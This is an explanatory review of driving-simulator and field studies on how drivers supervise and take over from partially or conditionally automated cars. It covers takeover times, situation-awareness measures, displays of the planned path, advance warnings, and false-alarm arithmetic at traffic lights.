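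*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a much worse outcome than the Leeds experiment. When a simulated Level 2 car reached its limits in a bend, all 32 drivers ended up in the oncoming lane. Their steering reaction times were only 1.18 to 1.74 s, including the time to put their hands back on the wheel. In Leeds, similar reaction times were enough to stay on the road.

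The same drivers faced *phantom braking*, in which the car's emergency brake activated for no reason. Twenty-five of the 32 could not override it with the accelerator, although half of the group had received information like that in a car's manual. Drivers may likewise struggle to cancel a needless stop when a car misreads a green light as red.

### Takeover times after a request

Far more research covers takeover requests, mostly at Level 3, where the driver's situation is quite different. In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024), for example, participants played Tetris on a tablet until a voice called out "Takeover".

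Zhang and co-workers' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies was the standard reference on takeover times for several years. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, review 100 articles published up to 2025 and find no single takeover time for all situations. Drivers take longer in heavy traffic and when doing many of the tasks that distract them from the road. Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many drivers too little.

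Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time to do so, as in Leeds. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, the mean takeover time was 2.07 s with a time budget of 3 s and 3.47 s with a budget of 11 s.

Real cars have produced both faster and slower responses. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean response time of 1.14 s from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Rakotonirainy, Glaser and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving Safety (CHAD) Study*, put 73 members of the public in an automated Renault on an Australian test track. The fastest took just under 3 s to respond to a request to take over, slower participants 4 to 5 s, and the slowest 6 to 7 s. A few never took over, perhaps because they were curious what the car would do. People who test cars for a manufacturer probably expect problems more than volunteers do, which may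 explain some of the difference.

The table separates the results by the driver's role and whether there was a request:

| Study | Driver's role | Takeover request | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | Supervises the steering | No | 1.1 to 5.8 s on average, depending on the failure |
| Rossi and colleagues | Supervises at traffic lights | No | 3.55 s on average at the first failure, from the start of yellow |
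| *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* | Supervises at Level 2 | No | 1.18 to 1.74 s |
| Studies in the 2019 meta-analysis | Mostly free to do other things | Mostly yes | 2.72 s on average |
| Rakotonirainy and colleagues | Free to do other things (Level 4 prototype) | Yes | Just under 3 s to 7 s |

The times with and without a request aren't directly comparable. A request gives the driver a clear signal to act and timing starts there, but the time measured in a silent failure includes how long the driver takes to work out that something is wrong. However, the supervising driver is meant to be watching the road already, whereas a Level 3 driver may first have to put down a phone.

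The time budgets differ even more. From the studies they reviewed, Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended budgets exceed the takeover time by 6 s on average, for a total of nearly 9 s. A car at 50 km/h travels about 120 m in that time. In the earlier examples, a driver whose car fails to brake for a red light at that speed without warning has only 1.3 to 2.5 s.

### Measuring situation awareness

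A takeover time doesn't reveal what the driver had understood. To measure situation awareness more directly, researchers use several methods:

- In the *situation awareness global assessment technique*, or SAGAT, they freeze the simulation, blank the screens and question the driver. At a traffic light they might ask what colour it was (perception), whether it applied to the driver's lane (comprehension) and whether the car was going to stop (projection).
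- In the *situation present assessment method*, or SPAM, they ask questions while the driving continues, and also time the answers.
- They can ask drivers to rate their own awareness afterwards, as Wang and colleagues did after each failure.
- They can infer awareness from eye movements, which they record continuously without interrupting the driver.

Each measure has a weakness. A freeze interrupts the drive and partly tests memory. Asking about the light during the approach prompts the driver to look at it. Ratings given afterwards can reflect the outcome. In Wang and colleagues' study, drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over successfully, but having just avoided a crash may also have led drivers to rate themselves higher. An eye tracker can record that a driver looked at a red light, but not whether the driver expected the car to stop.

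In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied drivers' eye movements in a Level 3 simulator. Participants watched videos or read news and sent messages while the car drove at 100 km/h. The car then issued a takeover request 5 s before a motorway exit, or on a stretch of road where nothing was happening. After removing unusable recordings, the researchers analysed 108 trials from 27 of the 42 participants.

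They calculated an awareness score from three measurements taken in the 5 s before the request. A larger pupil and longer fixations (pauses of the eye on one point) lowered the score, while longer saccades (the jumps between fixations) raised it. The weights were 36% for pupil size, 31% for fixations and 33% for saccades. These percentages came from a statistical method that gives more weight to measurements that vary widely and overlap little with the others, not from a comparison with drivers' answers to questions about the road.

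Higher scores went with faster reactions. A machine-learning model predicted the category of reaction time correctly in 81.8% of test cases, using the score, the driver's age, experience, sex and task, and the traffic scenario. The test set held only about 22 trials, so the model was correct on roughly 18, only about two more than the next-best model.

Wan and colleagues caution that the score isn't a direct measure of situation awareness and that the relationship may not be causal. Pupils also respond to brightness, so a bright video could change the score without changing what the driver understood about the road.

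### Why a fast takeover can still be a poor one

Wan and colleagues measured reaction time up to the moment the driver pressed a button marked "takeover". A driver could press it at once, without having looked at the road, and then steer badly. The researchers acknowledge that a fast response doesn't guarantee safe control, and recommend also measuring how hard the driver brakes and how steadily the car keeps its lane.

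Other results support this. On the Australian test track, drivers strayed from the planned path most in the first five seconds after taking over. The 32 drivers who left their lane in the bend had all reacted within two seconds. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given very little time take over quickly but control the car poorly, partly because they overreact.

At a red light, how hard the driver brakes can matter more than how soon. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to start braking 48 m before the line, as it should. One driver brakes after 1 s, but only at 2.5 m/s², still unsure whether the car will stop by itself. The car crosses the line at about 17 km/h. Another driver takes 2 s but is certain by then that the car won't stop by itself, and brakes at 7 m/s². That car stops more than 6 m before the line.

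## An experiment on showing the driver the planned path

The driver who brakes too gently in the last example doesn't know whether the car is about to stop by itself. A display of the car's planned path could show the driver this while there is still time to brake hard, even if the software has misread the light.

An Australian research team calls its display of the car's planned path the *shared intended pathway*. A head-up display, which projects images onto the windscreen, lays a coloured band over the road to show where the car will go and whether it will accelerate or brake. Queensland University of Technology's project description, *Can Automated Vehicles be safer by sharing the Vehicle's Intended Pathway*, gives the example of a driver who is unsure whether the car will stop at a stop sign. Spiessl had earlier built a similar display of the car's predicted path so that drivers could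 compare it with the road and notice the car drifting slowly out of its lane.

### What the photo experiment tested

*Is my AV crashing?* (2023) reports an online experiment on whether people can tell from such a path that the car is about to fail. The participants were 394 licensed drivers in Australia, with an average age of 28. Each looked at six photographs of traffic scenes with a planned path drawn on the road. Each scene had a safe version, in which the path showed the car handling the hazard correctly, and an unsafe version, in which it showed a silent failure that would end in a crash.

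The colour of the path showed whether the car would accelerate (green), cruise (yellow) or brake (red). The instructions weren't entirely clear, because a steady speed fits both their description of green as "maintain speed or go faster" and their description of yellow as neither accelerating nor braking.

Half of the versions also had blue boxes around the road users the car had recognised. Each scene therefore had four versions, safe or unsafe and with or without boxes, and the software picked one at random for each participant. The photograph stayed on the screen until the participant answered yes or no to whether a human needed to intervene. Beforehand, participants had seen an example of each answer and completed two practice trials, in which they had to correct any mistake before continuing.

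### What 87% means

Participants answered correctly 87% of the time (2,740 of 3,151 answers). They took 4.8 s on average for unsafe scenes and 6.0 s for safe ones, including the time to move the cursor and click.

Participants were quicker when the path was unsafe but also made more mistakes. The paper doesn't give separate percentages for safe and unsafe paths. If half of the answers concerned unsafe scenes, participants missed between 13% and 26% of the failures, so the 87% overstates their accuracy on the scenes where mistakes matter most.

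There are also too many answers for the number of participants. At six photographs each, 394 people would give 2,364 answers, but the analysis has 3,151, which would take about 525 people. It appears to include people the researchers say they excluded, such as those who had no valid licence or misunderstood what a semi-automated car is. Removing them might raise or lower the 87%.

No group saw the photographs without a path, so the experiment has no measured baseline for the 87%. But the safe and unsafe versions of each photograph differed only in the path, so a person who couldn't see it would have had to guess, and would have been right about half the time. The result therefore shows that people can read the path, but not how much the path adds to ordinary supervision, where a driver can also see and feel whether the car is slowing.

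On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the car at 5.46 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it was unsafe. They had just decided whether someone needed to intervene, so these ratings partly repeat that decision.

The boxes had no significant effect on accuracy, speed or trust. This was to be expected, because each scene had the same boxes whether the path was safe or unsafe, so they couldn't help anyone tell a safe path from an unsafe one. Boxes might work better if a missing box showed that the car had missed a pedestrian, but the experiment didn't test this.

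The instructions mentioned traffic lights as something a blue box could mark. However, the paper describes the failures as crashes with other road users and doesn't report a scene in which the car was about to run a red light.

### A path that crosses the stop line at red

Suppose a car with this display approaches a red light at 50 km/h and its software has misread the light as green. The car plans to keep its speed, so the path is yellow or green and, once the car is close enough, runs across the stop line. To catch the error, the driver has to:

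1. see that the light is red and applies to the car's lane
2. see the colour of the path, or where it ends
3. recognise that a car about to stop would have a red path ending at the line
4. decide that the path isn't merely about to change
5. brake hard before the last point at which the car can still stop.

Drivers can judge a path's colour much more easily than its length. From a driver's eye height of about 1.2 m, the end of a path 42 m ahead and the end of one 48 m ahead appear only 0.2 degrees apart, less than half the apparent width of the full moon. A bar across the road at the planned stopping point, like the red line on Tesla's screen, would be easier to find than the end of a band.

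The colours could also mislead. A driver who sees a green path in the corner of their eye might think the light is green, when the path only means that the car will drive on. In a simulator experiment that included a similar display, Wang and colleagues drew the path in green throughout, so it would stay green as the car ran a red light.

How early the driver could notice depends on how far ahead the path extends. If it covers the next H seconds, it reaches the stop line H seconds before the car does at a steady speed v. A car that usually brakes at a rate a should begin to slow v/(2a) seconds before that same moment. The path therefore reveals the error earlier than the lack of braking does by:

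notice gained = H − v/(2a)

Wang and colleagues' path covered 3 to 5 s. The table gives the notice gained for both lengths:

| Speed | 3 s path, usual braking 2 m/s² | 3 s path, usual braking 3 m/s² | 5 s path, usual braking 2 m/s² | 5 s path, usual braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 2.9 s | 3.6 s |
| 50 km/h | −0.5 s | 0.7 s | 1.5 s | 2.7 s |
| 70 km/h | −1.9 s | −0.2 s | 0.1 s | 1.8 s |

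Where the number is negative, the car should start braking before the path reaches the line, so the path's length doesn't help. A 3 s path is too short for a gently braking car at 50 km/h, and even a 5 s path barely helps at 70 km/h.

The path's colour could give the driver more notice than its length. If the path turned red as soon as the plan included any braking, a 3 s path would normally change colour up to 3 s before the car slowed. The driver could then notice if the path hadn't turned red, though a missing cue is easy to overlook, as with Tesla's red stop line.

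For a car waiting at a red light, the display helps only if the path appears before the wheels turn.

### From photographs to driving

Participants in the photo experiment were already looking at the scene and were asked to judge every path. A supervising driver has to look without being asked, after hundreds of earlier paths have been correct.

Failures were also common in the photographs. On the road they would be rare, so the same accuracy would produce many more false alarms for each real failure. Suppose a driver wrongly judged 5% of correct paths to be dangerous, and the car mishandled one red light in 10,000. The driver would intervene needlessly about 500 times for each real error. Most people would soon learn to wait and see what the car did, which would use up the extra time the path gives them to react.

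The answer times don't transfer to driving either. At 50 km/h, if the display shows the next 3 s of the car's path, the driver has about 2 s from when the path reaches the stop line until the last moment when hard braking, at 7 m/s², can stop the car before the line. With a 5 s path, the driver has about 4 s. Participants took longer than either, an average of 4.8 s, to answer for unsafe photographs. But they had to take in an unfamiliar scene and then use a mouse, while a driver has been watching the junction approach and only needs to press a pedal.

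*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) reports a second online experiment with the same display, using videos instead of photos. Participants watched six videos, each with 10 to 15 s of automated driving, and saw no display, the path alone, or the path with boxes. The path reduced the stress they reported and made them more inclined to use such a car. These ratings don't establish whether anyone would have noticed a failure sooner. The participants were probably the same people as in the photo experiment, because the two samples have the same size and average age and the photo experiment was part of a larger online study.

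### Planned paths in driving simulators

Some of the best evidence that a path display helps drivers intervene comes from an older experiment in a Toyota simulator, which had a car cabin inside a moving dome. Forty-eight Toyota employees supervised an automated car on an urban expressway with their hands off the wheel. For half of them, a small diagram on a head-up display constantly marked the car's position 1, 2 and 3 s ahead. The others saw an arrow only when the planned path changed. After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object in its lane and drove towards it without alerting the driver.

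The researchers analysed 44 of the drivers:

| Result | Future positions always visible | Arrow only when the plan changed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Average time left before the collision when they took hold of the wheel | 4.0 s | 2.2 s |
| Average time left when they took over the steering | 3.1 s | 2.0 s |

Each driver experienced only one silent failure, so nobody had practised for it.

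On average, drivers with the constant display took hold of the wheel 4.0 s before the collision, but the markers reached only 3 s ahead, so the drivers can't all have been waiting for a marker to touch the object. They may have noticed that the markers weren't moving aside the way they had when the car avoided an earlier object. Noticing that a car isn't planning to stop at a red light is a similar task, though probably a harder one. The experiment compared two displays, so it doesn't show how drivers would have done with neither.

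*Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023) examines how a projected path affects drivers' responses to silent failures. *Walking the Line*, an early abstract from Jung's group, describes a simulator study that compared drivers with and without such a display. Wang and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence that the path improves takeovers.

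Their own results from 2026 are less encouraging. They divided their 48 drivers into four groups of 12. One group saw the planned path, one saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, one saw both, and one saw neither. During a failure, the box display showed no box around the hazard, and the path display showed the path running straight into it.

No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. The groups were small, and Wang and colleagues calculate that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so it could have missed a useful benefit. Drivers tended to act very late. The hazards, or the cues to them, were visible for 8 to 15 s, but drivers took over with an average of only 1.1 s to spare.

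A further analysis suggests that the displays may have helped indirectly. Drivers who saw the path rated their situation awareness higher, and drivers with higher ratings were more likely to take over. In the statistical model, this indirect effect was 0.33 and the path's remaining direct effect was −0.34, so the two nearly cancel out. The direct effect is very uncertain (95% confidence interval −1.00 to 0.31). The ratings may also reflect how each failure ended.

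None of these simulator experiments appears to have tested a car running a red light. Wang and colleagues included a scene at a signalised junction, but the path in it ran into a pedestrian, so a driver could see that it was wrong without thinking about the signal.

### Objections to path displays

A display can draw the driver's eyes away from the road. This is a strong argument against showing the path only on a central touchscreen, like the one in a Model 3, but a weaker one against a head-up display. Feierle, Schlichtherle and Bengler (2021), in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display*, studied how drivers handled malfunctions in partially automated city driving. With a head-up display that placed information over the scene, drivers looked at the instrument cluster less and reported no more workload than with the ordinary display.

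The driver still has to look at both the path and the light. For a light 5 m above the road and 40 m away, the two are about 7 degrees apart, so looking from one to the other takes only a small eye movement. But a driver looking through the windscreen at the path isn't necessarily checking the light above it.

Clutter is a more serious problem, at least in Wang and colleagues' results. Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path, which suggests that the path made the boxes harder to take in. The photo experiment found no such harm, but its participants could study each picture for as long as they liked. To reduce clutter as the car approaches a signal, the display could replace the full path with a bar where the car plans to stop, and leave out boxes around vehicles that don't affect the decision.

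A box around the traffic light would be a poor substitute for the bar. It would show the driver that the software had detected the light, but not whether the software had identified it as red or whether the car would stop.

A path can also change too late to help. As the table above showed, a short path may reach the stop line only after the car should have begun to brake. A longer path gives the driver more notice, but the plan for 5 s ahead is more likely to change than the plan for 2 s ahead. If the end of the path jumps back and forth across the stop line, the driver will probably wait for it to settle. Smoothing the displayed path would stop the jumping but delay real changes. Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by showing only whether the car plans to stop, which should change less often than the exact path. But changing the display can't help much if the software switches from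 stopping to driving on when the car is 15 m from the line.

The evidence on reliance is mixed. In the photo experiment, trust dropped sharply when the path was unsafe, as it should with a good display. But Wang and colleagues' drivers trusted the car more with the path than without it, by about 16 points, or about 21 if they also saw boxes (ratings ranged from 0 to 91). They gave these ratings after silent failures, in which the display had just revealed a mistake. The findings are compatible because the first compares safe paths with unsafe ones, while the second compares a display with none. A driver could trust a car less whenever its path looks wrong and still trust it more overall because it has a display.

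More trust would be harmful if it led drivers to check the road less often. Feierle and colleagues also found higher trust with the head-up display. They judged the head-up display more likely to prevent crashes than the ordinary display, but many drivers crashed with either one. The researchers conclude that partially automated cars in cities need a further safeguard.

Showing the path at least gives drivers less reason to stop checking the light than showing a green icon does. No one knows whether drivers would keep checking after a year of correct paths. The Toyota drivers had used their display for about 20 minutes when the car failed, and the researchers left open whether the benefit would last once people were used to it.

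## Experiments on warning the driver in advance

The Toyota drivers had to work out from the markers that the car's plan was wrong. A car can also warn its driver some seconds ahead that something needs attention, or that the driver will have to take over. Most experiments on such warnings use Level 3 cars and obstacles on motorways, and none of those below included a car about to run a red light. The experiments still show how drivers use a few extra seconds, and how warnings change the way they watch the road.

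### Two warnings before an obstacle

A *two-stage warning* asks the driver to pay attention and, some seconds later, to take over. In *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (2021), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested how far apart the two messages should be. Their 32 participants, aged 19 to 26, played Tetris on a phone while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway at 100 km/h. A hazard such as a broken-down truck then blocked two of the three lanes.

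A voice said "attention please" and, after 3, 5, 7 or 9 s, "take over please". The second message always came 7 s before the car would have reached the hazard. Each driver experienced all four intervals:

| Interval between messages | Hand on the wheel, from the first message | Takeover time, from the second message | Situation awareness score | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 3.3 s | 1.52 s | 23.7 | 1.5 m/s² |
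| 5 s | 3.6 s | 1.15 s | 26.5 | 1.6 m/s² |
| 7 s | 4.4 s | 1.25 s | 25.5 | 1.5 m/s² |
| 9 s | 5.4 s | 1.52 s | 25.9 | 1.6 m/s² |

The average driver put a hand on the wheel about 0.3 s after the second message with the 3 s interval, and 1.4 s before it with the 5 s interval. Drivers also rated their situation awareness lowest after the 3 s interval, while their ratings hardly differed among the longer intervals. Zhang and colleagues recommend 5 s. They suggest that drivers responded more slowly again at 9 s because their attention had drifted back to other things.

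The low awareness at 3 s came mainly from drivers who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. These drivers seem to have obeyed the message promptly without taking in the scene, though this difference between personalities narrowly missed statistical significance.

The effect on safety was small or absent. Takeover times differed by less than 0.4 s, drivers steered and braked about equally hard at every interval, and nobody crashed. The task was easy, with 7 s left after the second message and no other traffic near the hazard.

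No group heard only one warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the first message helped. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that made this comparison. In one, drivers given two warnings took over better, had higher situation awareness and felt less stress. In the other, the first message was a request to monitor the road, and a takeover request might or might not follow. Drivers who received the first message took over faster and stayed further from a collision. At a junction, a car could similarly ask the driver to check the light without saying that anything is wrong.

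### Why a slower takeover can be a safer one

When a car gives only one warning, drivers usually take over later if the warning comes earlier. Liang and colleagues list experiments by Gold, Dogan, Shahini and their respective co-workers that varied the notice at Level 3. Subtracting the average takeover time from the notice gives the time left before the car reaches the hazard:

| Experiment | Notice | Average takeover time | Time left |
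|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
| Gold | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Dogan | 4 s | 2.28 s | 1.72 s |
| Dogan | 8 s | 2.80 s | 5.20 s |
| Shahini | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| Shahini | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| Shahini | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |

Gold's drivers had 2 s more notice in the second condition and took 0.8 s longer to respond, so they had 1.2 s more left after responding. They gained time because they spent only part of the extra notice understanding the situation and choosing what to do. The time left grows as long as each extra second of notice delays the response by less than a second, which was also the case in the Leeds steering experiment. More notice doesn't always increase takeover time. Clark and Feng measured 2.07 s with 4.5 s of notice and 1.91 s with 7.5 s.

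The same arithmetic applies to braking for a light. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h is about to run a red light, and it warns the driver 2.5 s before the last point at which hard braking, at 7 m/s², can stop it before the line. A driver who responds in 1.5 s has 1.0 s to spare and can stop by braking steadily at 3.5 m/s². If the warning comes 5 s before that point and the driver takes 2.5 s to respond, the response is 1 s slower, but the driver has 2.5 s to spare and can brake at only 2.0 m/s², which is also safer for anyone following closely.

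A designer who tried only to minimise takeover time would therefore choose very short notice, and drivers would respond quickly but badly. The time left, the braking required and the number of crashes are better measures than takeover time.

Liang and colleagues propose that as notice grows beyond the time the driver needs, outcomes improve, level off, and then slowly decline. They sketched this curve from their review and haven't fitted it to data. The decline reflects mostly discomfort and inefficiency, but Huang and Pitts, whom they cite, also warn that drivers who look up after a very early request and see nothing wrong may take it for a false alarm and not respond.

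The best amount of notice also varies with the driver and the speed. Older drivers in one study preferred 45 s of notice to 15 s. In another, 7 s suited driving at 100 to 130 km/h but was too long at 80 km/h.

### A countdown from 15 seconds

Drivers may also prepare more easily if they can see how much time remains. Marx, Ebinger and colleagues tested this in Graz with 41 drivers in a simulated Level 3 car (*Bringing the Driver Back In-The-Loop*). The drivers played a game on a tablet, and four times they had to take over and steer around a broken-down vehicle. A sound and a pulsing display announced each takeover 15 s ahead.

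Each driver saw one of four displays. One had no countdown, another counted down the 15 s warning in seconds, a third showed how many minutes of automated driving remained, and the fourth combined the two countdowns. All drivers received the 15 s warning, so the experiment compared ways of showing the time and did not compare a warning with no warning.

The displays did not significantly affect reaction time or any measure of driving. The clearest effects were on drivers' opinions and where they looked. Drivers rated the combined countdown more useful than the 15 s countdown alone. Those with the combined countdown looked at the road less than the other groups in the first takeover, but more in the fourth.

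Marx and colleagues suggest that the countdown distracted drivers until they had learned to use it. A new display could likewise take a driver's eyes off the traffic light for the first few days. They also acknowledge that the simple country road may have hidden any benefit to driving. With about ten drivers in each group, the experiment could have detected only large effects.

### Warnings for drivers who are supervising

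In a simulator at the University of Twente, van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016, *Supporting the changing driver's task*) asked 37 people aged 20 to 64 to supervise a partially automated car in slow motorway traffic. The drivers had to watch the road throughout. A tablet offered news and music. The car gave *soft warnings*, which asked for attention, and *hard warnings*, which asked the driver to take over. The researchers don't report how many seconds of notice the drivers got.

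Every driver tried three versions:

- sounds only
- sounds and an icon behind the steering wheel
- sounds and coloured lights around the windscreen, on the side where the driver should look. The lights were yellow for a soft warning and red for a hard one, and the seat also vibrated for a hard warning.

Where two motorways merged, the car showed either the icon or the lights, with no sound. Drivers noticed the lights in 19 of 23 cases (83%) and the icon in 9 of 22 (41%). The icon's position may explain part of this difference, because 13 people complained that the steering wheel blocked their view of it. A designer who put a small traffic-light icon in the instrument cluster would have to avoid the same problem.

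Noticing more did not lead to fewer crashes. In scenarios where the driver had to intervene, there were 7 crashes in 48 trials with sounds only, 6 in 47 with the icon and 10 in 49 with the lights. These differences could easily be due to chance, but van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of red light, sound and vibration may have startled some people. Seventeen participants found the lights annoying but effective at attracting attention.

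In another scenario, the vehicle in front left the lane, and the car could no longer drive itself. Drivers took back control in 39% of cases with sounds only, 56% with the icon and 55% with the lights. Average reaction times were 4.3, 4.9 and 5.3 s, respectively. None of these differences was statistically significant, but they fit the pattern in which drivers with more information act later and more appropriately.

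The researchers also froze the simulation to test drivers' situation awareness. When a vehicle was passing on the wrong side, at least 90% of drivers understood that it might cut in, but only 50 to 58% foresaw that they might then have to take over. The warnings pointed out the hazard but didn't show whether the car could handle it. After a message such as "traffic light ahead", a driver likewise doesn't know whether the car can handle the light.

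### Icons and sounds for a change that is still a minute away

Some changes are predictable much earlier. For example, a car following a planned route can warn the driver a minute before it leaves the motorway and needs closer supervision. In *Sound and vision*, Ponnambalam, de Zwart and Jansen (2023) of SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, studied how to announce such changes.

In an online experiment, 196 people watched videos from the driver's seat of a partially automated car while counting how often the number 4 appeared on a phone. Face icons on the dashboard showed the current and next levels of automation, and a shrinking bar showed the time left before the level changed. In three of the four versions, sounds also played 60, 30 and 10 s before the change. The *basic* version repeated one tone. The *simple* version used pitch and the gap between two tones to indicate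 the direction of the change and the time left, and the *complex* version also varied volume and harmony.

Before the researchers explained the system, 53% of participants who saw the silent version guessed its purpose correctly, compared with 60% for the simple sounds, 41% for the basic tone and 35% for the complex sounds. No two versions differed reliably. Participants tended to hear every sound as bad news, even when the car was about to take over more of the driving.

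The sounds were more useful once people knew what they meant. With the complex sounds, participants recognised that time was running out in 68% of cases, compared with 56% in silence. But they were poor at judging how much time had passed. Those who recognised that time was running out judged a 20 s gap to be 11 s with the complex sounds, 14 s in silence and 18 s with the basic tone. Ponnambalam and colleagues suggest using sound to convey that time is running out and a visual display to show how much is left.

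Nobody in this experiment had to drive, so it measured comprehension, not takeovers. It still suggests that if a car chimes before moving off at every green light, a new driver might think something is wrong and brake.

### Drivers who wait for the alert

Warnings can also lead drivers to watch the road less. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, reports this effect in a University of Toronto study of 24 experienced and 24 novice drivers in a Level 2 simulator. The car kept its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, and drivers could do a word-search task on a touchscreen at any time.

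Each driver met eight conflicts that a watchful person could see coming. In one, vehicles further ahead braked one after another behind a slow tractor. The car could handle four of the conflicts, but in the other four the driver had to act to avoid a collision. Each driver had one of three displays:

- The *baseline* display showed only whether the automation was on.
- The *alert* display also drew bars on the road to show how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the car could no longer cope. If a conflict exceeded the car's ability, the bars turned red, a brake icon appeared and the car beeped.
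- The *alert and traffic* display added a small diagram of the vehicles involved and where they might go.

The beeps came only when the conflict began, for example when the vehicle directly ahead switched on its brake lights. By then, signs of trouble on the road had been visible for about 10 s or more on average. The beeps therefore gave no advance notice, while the traffic diagram gave drivers information they could use to anticipate the conflict.

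The researchers counted how often drivers acted early or prepared to, for instance by moving a foot towards the brake. Compared with the baseline display, the odds of this were 2.6 times as high with the traffic diagram and about a quarter as high with the alert display. In 128 encounters, no driver in the alert group acted before a conflict began. These drivers were slower to look at the signs of trouble, looked at them less, and spent more time on the touchscreen. Some prepared to intervene but still waited for the beeps.

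The alerts did help once they sounded. When drivers had to act, those with the alert display kept a larger gap to the other vehicle than those with the baseline display, and those who also had the traffic diagram kept the largest gap. But in conflicts that the car could handle, where no takeover request sounded, drivers with only the alert display came closer to the other vehicle than the other two groups did.

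Drivers also trusted the automation more with either added display, although the car drove identically in all three groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust rose by 1.6 points with the alert display and 0.9 points with the alert and traffic display. He and colleagues conclude that the alerts led drivers to over-rely on the automation, and that the information on surrounding traffic counteracted this.

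The diagram received perfect data from the simulator and marked the coming conflicts, advantages that a diagram in a real car might lack. No group saw the diagram without alerts, so the experiment can't show whether drivers would have done just as well with the diagram alone. The alerts also worked every time, so waiting for them carried little risk. On the road, a driver who waits for an alert is unprotected if the system fails without giving one.

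### What the extra time and information changed

In these experiments, early notice and added information more consistently improved what drivers noticed and understood than how they drove, perhaps partly because several of the driving tasks were easy.

| Outcome | Improvements | No clear change, or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | Faster final response with 5 or 7 s between two warnings than with 3 or 9 s | Usually slower after a longer single notice; no clear change with a countdown |
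| Quality of the takeover | More time left after a longer notice; largest gaps with the traffic diagram | Similar acceleration at all four intervals; no clear reduction in crashes with icons or lights |
| Situation awareness | Higher with 5 s between warnings than with 3 s; more alerts noticed with lights than with icons | Less attention to the road with alerts alone |
| Trust | Higher with alerts, and with alerts plus the traffic diagram | Over-reliance with alerts alone |

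Higher trust is an improvement only if the driver keeps checking the road. Of the five experiments, only the Toronto one measured trust for each display. It did not vary how early the alert came, so it can't show whether longer notice by itself would raise or lower trust.

### Why almost every alarm would be false

The perfect alerts in Toronto also avoided false alarms. Errors at traffic lights are presumably rare, so even a good alarm would mostly sound when nothing is wrong.

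Suppose a car mishandles 1 signal in 10,000. An alarm catches 90% of these errors, and also sounds at 1% of the signals that the car handles correctly. Over a million signals:

- The car makes 100 errors. The alarm catches 90 and misses 10.
- The car handles 999,900 signals correctly. The alarm sounds at 9,999 of them.

Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, or about 1 in 112. A driver who passes ten signals a day would hear a false alarm about every ten days and a real one about every three years.

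In general, if p is the share of signals that the car mishandles, d the share of errors that the alarm catches, and f the share of correctly handled signals at which it sounds, then:

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same alarm becomes less believable as the car improves:

| Signals mishandled | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
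| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

If the car errs at 1 signal in 10,000, half of the alarms would be real only if the alarm sounded at no more than about 1 in 11,000 correctly handled signals. Engineers could get closer to that rate by making the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more errors. The example's assumption that the alarm catches 90% of errors is already generous, because the alarm could miss lights that the software misreads with high confidence.

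An alarm that is right once in 112 times still gives the driver a good reason to look at the light, because it raises the probability of an error from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112. Three or four false alarms a month are a small burden if the driver only has to glance at the light. But if the alarm is an instruction to brake, the driver might brake needlessly about 111 times for every real error, often in front of other traffic.

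People don't always respond to warnings in the way calculated to be best. He and colleagues cite research on the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people stop responding to a warning that is often false. They also cite the opposite risk, that people rely too much on a warning that is nearly always right.

Either effect could cancel the benefit. Suppose a driver without an alarm prevents 85% of the car's errors from becoming violations, so 15% get through. Add the alarm that catches 90% of errors, and suppose the driver responds in time to 95% of the real alarms:

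- If the driver watches as carefully as before, only 6% of errors get through.
- If the driver stops watching and waits for the alarm, 14.5% get through, almost as many as without it.
- If the driver stops watching and also responds to only 80% of real alarms, because so many others were false, 28% get through.

These percentages are invented, but they show why a test of an alarm must also measure how drivers behave when it stays silent.

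### Why drivers may stop noticing routine notices

An intent display could instead announce every planned manoeuvre. This avoids false alarms, because the notice doesn't claim that anything is wrong.

But the driver would rarely see a wrong notice. If half of the signals are green and the car drives through a red light at 1 in 10,000 signals, about 1 in 5,000 "driving on" notices would appear at a red light. A driver who sees five "driving on" notices a day would see a wrong one less than once in two and a half years. Drivers ignore alarms that are wrong too often, but they may start to ignore these notices because they are almost always right.

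*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something a person encounters repeatedly. Van den Beukel and colleagues expect soft warnings to be especially vulnerable to it, because drivers may see them as false alarms. They suggest that important hard warnings may need to start out very urgent so that drivers still notice them after getting used to them. The drawback is that urgent warnings can frighten drivers, as several people reported of the hard warnings in their study.

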